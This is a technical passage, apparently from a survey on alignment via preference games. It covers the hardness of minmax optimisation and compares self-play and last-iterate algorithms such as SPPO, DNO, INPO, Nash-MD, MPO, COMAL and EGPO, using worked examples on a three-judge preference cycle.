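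A real language model conditions each token on the earlier ones. If it could set all these probabilities freely, it could represent any distribution over the three-token responses, and linear programming would again find the equilibrium. So the game is hard here only because the model cannot represent most policies.

### The results of 2026

The difficulty could have come from requiring x = y, and a hardness proof from 2021 needed constraints that linked the two players' choices. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) removed both conditions, proving that finding any approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even if each player may choose every parameter freely between 0 and 1.

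Earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other. This doesn't work in a minmax problem, because if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built their function from two PPAD-hard problems, so that every stationary point solves at least one of them. One problem concerns a logic circuit with feedback loops, in which a wire carries a 1 if the players' numbers for it are far apart and a 0 if they are close together. If every gate works correctly at a stationary point, the numbers solve the circuit problem. If some gate fails, the players' numbers for it are nearly equal, and the function is designed so that they then solve the second problem.

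This result assumes that PPAD is different from P. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a bound without this assumption for algorithms that can only query the function's value and gradient at chosen points, as gradient-based training does. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters d, even if the required accuracy ε shrinks only polynomially with d. The bound holds even with unlimited computation between queries. For minimisation, the corresponding number is of order 1/ε² and does not depend on d.

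The functions in these proofs are complicated, so it remained open whether simple ones were easy. In June, two groups independently showed that quadratic functions are already hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that quadratic problems and games between two teams of two players are PPAD-complete.

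The boundary between easy and hard problems is now fairly clear. If every product in a quadratic function multiplies one player's variable by the other's, the function is bilinear and the problem is easy. The problem becomes hard when both players also have products of their own variables, such as x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, which curve upwards in one direction and downwards in another. If the problem is non-convex for only one player, algorithms can still find a stationary point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

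None of this work assumes that f is antisymmetric, as it is in preference games, but antisymmetry doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Any minmax problem becomes an antisymmetric one with twice as many parameters per player if each player takes both roles, as in the construction used above for Hazan and Koren's bound. Every stationary point of the new problem contains a stationary point of the original.

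In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied the smallest case, with one parameter per player, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that the problem is CLS-hard and that any deterministic algorithm that queries values and gradients needs at least about 1/√ε queries. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, the class of searches in which every step improves some score. Minimisation with two parameters is also CLS-hard, so the result extends the earlier ones to very small problems but doesn't show that minmax is harder than minimisation at that size.

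### Accuracy and the exponential time hypothesis

The PPAD results above apply when the required accuracy becomes finer as the number of parameters grows. A developer doesn't need this, because a policy that no rival beats more than 51% of the time would be good enough for a model of any size. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) show that finding symmetric solutions remains hard at some fixed accuracy, but only under a stronger assumption. Their 2026 paper lists the fixed-accuracy case as open for games between teams with a fixed number of members if the solution need not be symmetric.

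Fixed-accuracy results usually assume PPAD-ETH, which *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) defines as the conjecture that End-of-the-Line takes time exponential in the size of its circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. It is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude claim to refute ETH, which raises the question of whether PPAD-ETH is false too.

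These refutations, even if correct, do not appear to refute PPAD-ETH. An End-of-the-Line problem translates into a 3-SAT problem of about the same size, so a sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm would refute PPAD-ETH. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that the claimed algorithms lose their advantage when a translation increases the number of variables by a logarithmic factor. They therefore save no more than a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and PPAD-ETH allows savings of that size. The algorithms also do not refute the weaker assumption that PPAD differs from P, because their running times are far from polynomial. The exponential query bound does not depend on either assumption.

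### From hard instances to real training

A hardness theorem proves only that some instances are hard, and the instances in these proofs encode circuits and enormous graphs. Nobody has shown that human preferences and language models produce similar instances. Worst-case results are also discouraging for reward-based training, but developers still train useful models with it.

A nearly stationary policy may also not be what a developer wants, because a rival can still beat it often. Suppose that in the three-judge cycle, the simplest network, with one parameter per response, answers y₁ 99.98% of the time and the other two 0.01% each. Without a KL penalty, no component of its gradient against itself is larger than 0.00002, because responses it almost never gives contribute almost nothing. The network is therefore very nearly stationary, but a rival that always answers y₃ beats it two times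 in three. Reward-based training has the same weakness, since its gradient also nearly vanishes when a policy almost always gives a poor response.

In a preference game, the win rate is bilinear in the two policies however complicated the network, and with a KL penalty there is exactly one equilibrium among all possible policies. The hard instances lack this helpful structure. The problem is convex-concave for an algorithm that works on the probabilities directly, and a network flexible enough to approximate any policy could in principle follow the same path as that algorithm. The three-token model, which draws each token separately, is too inflexible for this. Modern language models are far more flexible, but they cannot represent every policy either, and the hardness theorems don't determine how much flexibility is enough.

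## How does self-play replace the game with a series of minimisations?

To solve a preference game with a neural network, developers usually make the network imitate an algorithm that works directly on probabilities. Most methods imitate multiplicative weights, because each of its steps is a penalised reward problem, which developers already know how to solve. Because the game is symmetric, they have to solve each problem for only one player.

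### One network instead of two

The obvious approach to a two-player game is to train two networks against each other. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed theoretically that learning from general preferences can be reduced to a game between two reinforcement learners. If preferences depend only on the final state, each player can independently run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may keep changing. Language models fit this case because the final state is the finished response. The paper leaves open whether ordinary single-player reinforcement learning would also work.

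Swamy and colleagues showed that a single player is enough, although its reward changes as it learns. Their argument uses the antisymmetry of the payoff, P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, which only changes sign when the two responses are swapped. Both players are therefore rewarded for a response according to its win rate against the other's policy. Two players that start alike stay identical, so the developer can train just one.

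Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimax winner. They tested their method on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When the preferences among three options formed a cycle, their method found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly, while a method that kept refitting a reward model ended up choosing a single option. They also proved that self-play converges faster when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. The error of the average policy after T rounds then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T in general.

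### The step that the methods share

In round t, the developer freezes the current policy π_t as the opponent and treats P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of response y against it, as a reward. The new policy maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

The solution is the multiplicative-weights update:

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

(Some papers write η for the weight of the penalty and divide the win rate by η.) Without the penalty, the new policy would be a best response to π_t and could switch from one response to another each round.

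The table shows the calculation for the first step of the earlier run on the three-judge cycle, where η = 6. Subtracting 1/2 from the win rates changes only Z_t.

| Response | π_t | Win rate against π_t | exp(6 × (win rate − 1/2)) | Product | π_(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| y₂ | 0.250 | 0.458 | 0.779 | 0.195 | 0.192 |
| y₃ | 0.250 | 0.542 | 1.284 | 0.321 | 0.316 |

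The products sum to 1.016. Dividing them by that sum gives the new policy, which beats the old one 50.5% of the time. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that every exact step produces a policy that beats the previous one with probability at least 1/2 + KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)/η, which it calls monotonic improvement. The name is misleading when preferences are cyclic, because a policy can beat its predecessor at every step and still lose to an earlier one. In this run, the policy later lost to the one it had started from.

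### Turning the step into a loss

With a real model, the developer can only train the network towards π_(t+1) on a sample of responses. Taking logarithms of the update gives an equation for each response:

log(π_(t+1)(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The network can compute the left-hand side for any policy. The right-hand side contains two unknowns, the win rate and log Z_t. Estimating the win rate requires comparisons with several of the model's own responses, and log Z_t involves a sum over all possible responses.

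Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) estimates the first unknown and guesses the second. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample K responses to each prompt, have a preference model compare them with one another, and use each response's average result as its estimated win rate, P̂(y). They replace log Z_t with η/2, its value when every response has a win rate of 1/2. The loss is a squared error, averaged over responses from π_t:

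L_SPPO = E[(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y) − 1/2))²].

At the start of a round, the gradient of this loss is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient for the win rate, with 1/2 subtracted to reduce noise. Using η/2 as the guess for log Z_t works well if the steps are small, because the two differ by at most η²/8. In the example, log Z_t is 3.016 and η/2 is 3. With η = 200, the loss's target for the probability of y₃, which is already 0.25, would be more than 4,000 times its current value. A probability can't exceed 1, so training would end at a different policy from the one the exact step gives.

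Wu and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in fitting each response separately. A loss on pairs, such as DPO's, controls only the gap between winner and loser, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the loser's falls further. SPPO's loss sets a higher target probability for any response that wins more than half its comparisons. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises basing the size of these adjustments only on the estimated win rate, and rescales them according to how similar the winner and loser are in meaning.

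Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, removes log Z_t by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. Let

g(y, y') = (1/η) [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))].

After an exact step, g(y, y') equals the difference in win rates, d(y, y') = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t). DNO passes both numbers through the sigmoid and compares them by cross-entropy:

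L_DNO = −E[σ(d) log σ(g) + σ(−d) log σ(−g)].

This is the loss from the student email example, with σ(d) in place of the share of judges who preferred the apology. Its minimum is at g = d. The sigmoid only measures error, and using it requires no assumption about the judges. In the three-judge cycle, the win rates of y₃ and y₂ differ by 0.083, so the target for that pair is σ(0.083) ≈ 0.521.

The equation g = d holds for every pair of responses, so the training pairs can come from any source, including the current policy or a stronger model. Rosset and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the exact step, the expected squared distance between the trained policy and that step falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. The constant in this bound is large if the training pairs cover the new policy's responses poorly.

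### Losses that need only comparisons

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) avoids estimating win rates altogether. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, solve the game with KL penalties, so their step also pulls the policy towards the reference:

π_(t+1)(y) = m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t, where m(y) = π_ref(y)^(βη) π_t(y)^(1−βη).

In their experiments βη was 1/3, which gives the reference policy a third of the weight in m. As before, log Z_t cancels when we compare two responses. Let

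h_t(y, y') = log(π(y)/m(y)) − log(π(y')/m(y')).

The exact step makes h_t equal to η d(y, y'). The loss replaces the win rates with the recorded picks:

L_INPO = (1/N) Σ (h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2)².

IPO uses the same substitution, and it works here if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_t. For example, if the policy gives only responses A and B, and judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, minimising the loss makes h_t(A, B) equal to 0.1η, as the exact step requires.

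Zhang and colleagues instead generated eight responses to each prompt, ran a knockout tournament with a preference model, and trained only on the best response paired with the worst. If the preference model always picks the more likely winner, A beats B in every recorded pair and the minimum moves to 0.5η, which makes the step five times too large for this pair.

Online IPO shortens each round to a single gradient step. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the IPO loss to pairs that the current policy has just generated. When they differentiate the loss, they treat the policy that generated the pairs as fixed, which amounts to freezing the opponent. If the pairs come from a fixed policy, the best response to that policy under the KL penalty minimises the loss. When the policy generates its own pairs,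 the gradient vanishes only if the policy is a best response to itself, which makes it the equilibrium of the game with KL penalties. They also prove that the expected gradient is the same as in self-play, where the policy increases its penalised win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

This result shows where the updates stop but does not prove that they get there. Each gradient step also changes the responses used to average the loss in the next step, so the loss need not fall as the policy approaches equilibrium.

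DPO lacks this property even when it trains on fresh pairs. In the example with A and B and a uniform reference policy, the log-ratio of their probabilities is 0.1/β at equilibrium, but online DPO converges to log(0.6/0.4)/β, or 0.405/β. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the two methods agree only if judges are evenly split. Making β about four times as large for DPO would nearly match the equilibrium in this example, but a pair with a 90% majority would need a factor of 5.5.

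| Method | What the loss fits | What the judge supplies | Policy that anchors the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Change in one response's log-probability | Estimated win rate of that response | Current |
| DNO, in theory | Difference between two such changes | Estimated win rates of both responses | Current |
| INPO | Difference between two such changes | One pick per pair | Current and reference |
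| Online IPO | Difference between two changes from the reference | One pick per pair | Reference |

### A minimisation inside a loop

SPPO, DNO and INPO are nested optimisations. In each round the developer generates new responses, collects new judgements and trains the network, ideally until it reaches the minimum of that round's loss. The opponent then changes, which changes the target. Within a round, a falling loss shows that the network is fitting the current target. Losses from different rounds measure distances to different targets, so comparing them does not show progress towards equilibrium.

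Each round is expensive, so developers run few of them. Zhang and colleagues ran three, and Rosset and colleagues ran three or six. The earlier regret argument shows how little this guarantees. With the best step size, the win rate of a rival π' against the average policy exceeds 1/2 by at most

√(KL(π' ‖ π₁)/(2T)),

where π₁ is the starting policy. After three rounds, the bound rules something out only for rivals whose divergence from π₁ is below 1.5. A rival that always gives an answer that π₁ gives one time in a hundred has a divergence of 4.6. Making sure that it wins no more than 55% of the time would take about 920 exact rounds. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented DNO for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and each round took them 11 to 14 hours. At that pace, 920 rounds would take more than a year. Real training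 may do better than the bound, but the theory cannot explain why three rounds would be enough.

Most of these guarantees also concern the average policy. In one of the robot experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the judge compared where a simulated four-legged robot finished, and each position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. During training, the robot's finishing position kept moving round the circle. The average of all its policies covered the circle fairly evenly, as the equilibrium does, but a single checkpoint would favour one part of it. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the average policy unrealistic, and their practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

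INPO is an exception, because its pull towards the reference policy lets Zhang and colleagues prove that the final policy also converges. But their bound on that policy's divergence from equilibrium is at least 32/(β²(T + 1)), which is still in the millions after three rounds with the β of about 0.0017 that they used.

All these bounds assume that the network fits each target exactly. If training leaves an error of up to ε in the exponent of each update, the regret argument adds 2ε/η to the bound, and further rounds do not reduce this term. A smaller step size η increases this term but reduces the existing term η/8. Their sum is smallest at η = 4√ε, where it equals √ε. An error of 0.01 would be very small for a response of several hundred tokens, yet the bound would still allow a rival to win 60% of the time, however many rounds are run. This is a worst case, since errors that vary randomly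 between rounds would partly cancel.

Rosset and colleagues warn that a mistake in the judging step carries over into later rounds, because each round builds on the previous round's responses. The only remedy they give is to return to the round where the mistake began.

### Where practical DNO departs from its theory

Rosset and colleagues could not obtain accurate win rates, so their practical version of DNO trains with the DPO loss instead of the DNO loss above. In each round, the model generates five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo adds one. GPT-4 Turbo then scores all six from 0 to 6. A response that scores 5 or 6 can be a winner, and the loser must usually score at least two points lower. The model trains on these pairs, with the current policy as the reference.

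This makes the targets much more extreme. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so σ(d) cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, but the DPO loss sets the target to 1. Rosset and colleagues argue that multiplying the win rates and the penalty by the same constant leaves the exact step unchanged and brings the targets closer to 1. They keep only pairs with large score gaps so that this constant need not be too big. Tsai and colleagues object that a large gap between ratings is not necessarily a large gap between win rates, and they did not measure how good the approximation is. Since the scores always rank a prompt's responses consistently, the DPO loss also has no finite minimum if the network can set each probability freely. The size of the step then depends on the length of training and the learning rate, whereas in the theory η sets it.

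The opponent also changes, because GPT-4 Turbo's answer is one of the six that the judge compares, so a response competes partly against the teacher as well as π_t. In the re-implementation, where GPT-4o was the teacher, its answers were the winners in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the round. Both teams also reused some pairs from earlier rounds without scoring them again, which brings back older opponents.

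The most important departure is that the pairs cannot form a cycle, because a single score for each response puts a prompt's six responses in order. In the three-judge example, a scorer that reflected the judges' average view would give all three responses the same score, and the filter would discard every pair. Rosset and colleagues defend the scores as a best effort at general preferences, because GPT-4 Turbo sees the six responses side by side and may score a response differently alongside different ones. But both teams generated new responses to each prompt in only one round, so even scores that shifted in this way could not have produced a cycle in the training data.

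Rosset and colleagues suggest that a carefully designed iterative DPO algorithm could approach the equilibrium of any preference function. Their proof covers the loss with exact win rates, and Tsai and colleagues write that its guarantees do not apply to the practical version. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary repeated DPO on a cycle of three responses, and it failed.

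## How can the final policy be made to converge?

Either of two changes to multiplicative weights makes the last iterate converge. The first adds the KL penalty to the game, so that every step also pulls the policy towards the reference, but this moves the equilibrium. The second calculates win rates against an estimate of the opponent's next policy instead of its current one, which requires either more work per step or stronger assumptions about the game.

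### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues call their algorithm Nash-MD, after mirror descent, the family of gradient methods to which multiplicative weights belongs. Each update begins by mixing the current policy with the reference:

m_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1−βη) π_ref(y)^(βη) / C,

where C makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a geometric mixture, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The algorithm then takes a multiplicative-weights step that starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent:

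π_(t+1)(y) = m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)) / Z.

The INPO step starts from the same mixture but uses π_t as the opponent.

The next table shows one Nash-MD update on the three-judge cycle. It uses the same starting policy and step size (η = 6) as the earlier run that spiralled outwards. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1, so the reference has a weight of ηβ = 0.6 in the mixture.

| Response | π_t | m_t | Win rate against m_t | π_(t+1) |
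|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.398 | 0.500 | 0.396 |
| y₂ | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.484 | 0.273 |
| y₃ | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.516 | 0.331 |

The policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.012 after one update and to 0.0005 after two more. Without the penalty, it rises to 0.123 over the same three updates.

Let π* be the equilibrium of the penalised game. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

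KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − βη) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The pull towards the reference produces the factor 1 − βη, and the term 2η² accounts for the error from taking finite steps. If η stays fixed, the bound levels off at 2η/β. The algorithm can also converge to the wrong policy, because its opponent is the mixture rather than the policy. With a reference policy of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the penalised equilibrium computed earlier is (0.419, 0.230, 0.352), but Nash-MD with η = 6 converges to (0.437, 0.183, 0.379).

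The step size therefore has to shrink during training. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the bound becomes

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

For β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. At that divergence, a rival's win rate against the final policy could still be 7 percentage points higher than its win rate against π*. Reducing the difference to one point would take about 4 million updates. These numbers are upper limits, and the cycle above needed only three updates. Munos and colleagues emphasise that the bound does not depend on the probability the reference policy gives its rarest response, which is tiny for a language model.

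### A faster guarantee

INPO needs no shrinking step because it uses the current policy as the opponent, and the only policy that its update leaves unchanged is the penalised equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) uses an equivalent update, called magnetic mirror descent because the reference attracts the policy like a magnet.

Let M be the largest distance of any preference probability from 1/2. M is never more than 1/2, and in the three-judge cycle it is 1/6. The theorem behind MPO implies that, for step sizes up to β/(β² + M²), each step multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − βη. With the largest of these steps, the factor is

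1/(1 + β²/M²).

Convergence is called linear when the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. If M = 1/2 and β = 0.1, the factor is 1/1.04, so reducing the divergence from 1 to 0.01 takes about 120 steps. With β = 0.01, it takes about 11,500 steps.

The theorem allows only small steps when the penalty is weak. In the INPO experiments, β was about 0.0017 and the step size η was about 200. For M = 1/2, the theorem would allow a step of only about 0.0067, roughly 30,000 times smaller, so it can't explain the INPO results. On the three-judge cycle, exact steps of size 200 would drive the policy away from the equilibrium, though real training does not take exact steps.

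### Moving the reference

All these methods converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which some rivals can beat, as shown earlier. A smaller β reduces this bias, but dividing a small β by ten multiplies the number of steps by about a hundred, by the formula above.

MPO and COMAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoid this trade-off by moving the reference. The developer solves the penalised game, makes its equilibrium the new reference, and solves the game again. To see why this works, let ρ be the current reference and π⁺ the equilibrium of the game with that reference, so that

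π⁺(y) = ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π⁺)/β) / Z.

From now on, let π* be an equilibrium of the original game, without penalties. Taking logarithms of the equation and averaging over responses from π* gives an expression that contains log Z. Averaging over responses from π⁺ gives log Z itself. Combining the two,

KL(π* ‖ ρ) − KL(π* ‖ π⁺) = [P(π* ≻ π⁺) − 1/2]/β + KL(π⁺ ‖ ρ).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, because π* is preferred to every other policy with probability at least one half. Each new reference is therefore closer to π* than the last, unless the reference has stopped changing.

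The equation for π⁺ looks like a multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/β, but it uses win rates against the new policy π⁺ instead of the old one. This change alone makes the policies spiral inward instead of outward.

| Reference | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence from equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 | 54.2% |
| After one round | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 0.030 | 53.2% |
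| After two rounds | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.016 | 51.2% |

With β = 0.1, each round roughly halves the divergence. With β = 0.01, each round would divide it by about 90 near the equilibrium, but the game in each round would be harder to solve. The penalty does not have to shrink over time, since the argument works for any β.

Liu and colleagues saw repeated IPO and DPO fail on the cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. INPO converged on this cycle, but not to the equilibrium of the original game, which is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). COMAL reached that equilibrium.

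Developers training a real model can't tell when they have solved the penalised game. MPO therefore moves the reference after a fixed number of iterations. In an ablation, its developers kept the reference fixed throughout, and the model did significantly worse. Liu and colleagues used INPO to solve each game and moved the reference when training began to converge or overfit. Their method has three levels, because the loop over references contains a loop of INPO steps, each of which is a minimisation.

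These results treat a policy as a list of probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple policy-gradient self-play also converges for more general parameterised policies, though the penalty may need to be strong. Moving the reference removes this requirement because each round's game has a stronger penalty.

### Looking ahead

The product game f(x, y) = xy shows why it helps to use the opponent's next position. Suppose each player could respond to where the other is about to be:

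x_new = x − ηy_new,  y_new = y + ηx_new.

Squaring the new positions and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (x² + y²)/(1 + η²).

In the product game, the ordinary simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², while the implicit step divides it by the same number. The step is called implicit because the new positions appear on both sides of its equations. They can be found with algebra in the product game, but finding them in a preference game means solving one of the penalised games above.

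The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, estimates the new positions instead. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, returns to the starting point and takes the real step with that gradient:

x_trial = x − ηy,  y_trial = y + ηx,
x_new = x − ηy_trial,  y_new = y + ηx_trial.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. Ordinary steps of that size increase it by almost exactly the same factor.

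The extragradient method measures two gradients per step. Optimistic methods, which go back to a 1980 paper by Leonid Popov, need only one new gradient, because they assume that the gradient will change in the next step by as much as it did in the last:

x_new = x − η(2y − y_old),  y_new = y + η(2x − x_old).

With η = 0.1, these steps shrink the distance by a factor of about 160 over 1,000 steps, using half as many gradients.

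Progress can be slower in other games. According to Cai and colleagues, the last iterate of either method has, in the worst case, an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps. Versions that also pull each step towards the starting point achieve 1/T, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

### EGPO

Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox method of 2004 extends the extragradient idea to mirror descent, so it can use multiplicative steps that keep probabilities positive. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply a method of this kind to the game with KL penalties. With m_t again standing for the geometric mixture of π_t and the reference, one update is

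π_trial(y) = m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z,
π_(t+1)(y) = m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_trial)) / Z'.

The trial step is the INPO step. The real step starts from the same mixture but uses the trial policy as the opponent.

Zhou and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − βη. If the estimated win rates are noisy, the policy converges just as fast, but only to within a distance of the equilibrium that increases with the variance of the noise.

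The proof requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For ten-token responses, the limit is about 4 × 10^−52, and no training run could make progress with such small steps. The number N comes from an inequality that is looser than necessary. If the proof uses the largest payoff, M, instead, it works with η = 1/(β + M) when the win rates are exact, and the factor per step becomes

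M/(β + M).

With M = 1/2, reducing the divergence a hundredfold takes about 26 steps for β = 0.1 and 233 for β = 0.01. The guarantee for magnetic mirror descent was 120 and 11,500 steps. Looking ahead therefore helps most when the penalty is weak. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's advantage over four other methods was also largest at β = 0.01, the smallest penalty they tried, and Nash-MD with a fixed step stopped improving before it reached the equilibrium.

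To approach the equilibrium of the original game, EGPO starts from a uniform reference policy and sets β in proportion to the acceptable duality gap. With the larger step size, about 170,000 exact updates ensure that no ten-token response beats the final policy more than 51% of the time. The average policy of plain multiplicative weights needs about 590,000 updates for the same guarantee. If 55% is good enough, EGPO needs about 27,000 updates and the average policy 23,500, so EGPO's only benefit at that level is that the developer can use the final policy instead of an average.

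EGPO also avoids nested optimisation. Zhou and colleagues start from a squared loss like that of IPO:

L = E[(h(y, y') − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ))/β)²],

where h(y, y') is, as in IPO, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference, and μ is the opponent. If the model has one parameter per response and the pairs y, y' come uniformly from all responses, a single gradient step on this loss carries out the trial step exactly. A second gradient step, from the original parameters but with the trial policy as μ, completes the update.

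The match is exact only for such a simple model. In a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes others. Uniform sampling is also impossible, since almost every string of tokens is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which flattens the distribution, and allowing only the ten most likely tokens at each position.

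### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Chen and colleagues dispense with the penalty altogether. Their algorithm keeps an auxiliary policy q_t besides the policy π_t:

π_t(y) = q_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_(t−1))) / Z,
q_(t+1)(y) = q_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z'.

The auxiliary policy follows multiplicative weights, except that its win rates are measured against π_t. Applying the latest available win rates to the auxiliary policy a second time, as a forecast of the next ones, gives π_t. Near the equilibrium of the three-judge cycle, with η = 2, ordinary multiplicative weights increases the divergence by about 4% per step, while this optimistic version reduces it by about 4%.

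Chen and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial burn-in phase. The number of steps needed to reach a duality gap of δ then grows only with log(1/δ). The next table compares this with other guarantees for the original game and includes ONPO, an optimistic method that the developers of INPO published in 2025. The step counts omit constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the whole rate.

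| Method | Steps to reach gap δ | Which iterate | Type of step | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1/δ² | Average | Single | Step size must suit δ |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average | Nested | Assumes exact inner steps |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average | Nested | Assumes exact inner steps |
| Nash-MD | No guarantee | Last | Nested | Converges to the penalised equilibrium |
| COMAL | No rate proved | Last | Nested | Some equilibrium uses every response |
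| MPO | 1/δ² or no rate (disputed) | Last | Nested | Reference must keep moving |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Last | Single | Uniform reference, penalty chosen to suit δ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ) | Last | Single | Some equilibrium uses every response |

Chen and colleagues list a rate of 1/δ² for MPO, but Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence. The theorem in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* about moving the reference gives no rate.

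Chen and colleagues also ran these algorithms on randomly generated games with 10 or 100 responses. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings, perhaps because ten gradient steps were too few for each inner problem. Even with so few steps, they took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the single-step methods. The methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at a gap that depended on the penalty. The optimistic method's gap kept shrinking when the policy was a list of probabilities, and the method still did best with neural networks. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

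### Can every response belong to the equilibrium?

The logarithmic rate requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. No response can win more than half the time against an equilibrium, and the equilibrium's own responses win exactly half the time against it on average. Since every possible response has positive probability here, each one must win exactly half the time against the equilibrium.

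This condition holds for the three-judge cycle but not for text. A language model gives even a string of random tokens a positive probability, so the condition has to cover such strings. For it to hold, each would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, but judges would almost never prefer one. The condition also fails whenever one response beats all the others, since the equilibrium then uses only that response. It might hold for a shortlist of good answers that beat one another in cycles. The convergence theorem for COMAL makes the same assumption about all the responses that the starting model can produce, although the argument above that the divergence shrinks does not need it.

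Even where the condition holds, the convergence that the theorem guarantees can be extremely slow. Let p be the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. The length of the burn-in phase grows with 1/p⁶, and the guaranteed progress per step afterwards is proportional to p³. Since p is at most 1/N, p³ is below 10^−153 for ten-token responses. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, so the algorithm may be much faster, but the theorem doesn't give developers a useful bound on the number of steps they need.

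An older theorem requires only that the equilibrium be unique, but its constants are exponentially worse, and nearly identical responses make a unique equilibrium unlikely.

Cai and colleagues describe a 2024 result showing that the optimistic method's last iterate can take arbitrarily long to converge, depending on the game. Chen and colleagues note that this happens even when each player has only two moves. This does not contradict the logarithmic rate, because the constants in that rate depend on the game and have no upper limit.

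The algorithm adds up win rates from the whole of training, which is one cause of delay. A response that did badly for a long time can have a tiny probability when it starts to do well. If its probability has fallen to 10^−20 and it then gains an advantage of one percentage point over the policy, it needs about 4,600 steps with η = 1 to become common again. The penalised methods recover faster because they multiply old log-probabilities by 1 − βη at every step, so early results gradually lose their influence.

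Cai and colleagues avoid the slow cases by making the average policy the last iterate. At each step, the players use the average of all the policies an optimistic algorithm has produced so far. Because payoffs are linear, the algorithm can calculate from the results what its latest policy alone would have scored. The gap of the last iterate is then at most proportional to (log N)/T in every zero-sum game. But a language model playing this way would have to store or imitate a mixture of many networks, which developers hoped to avoid by using the last iterate.

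### Convergence and the additive defect

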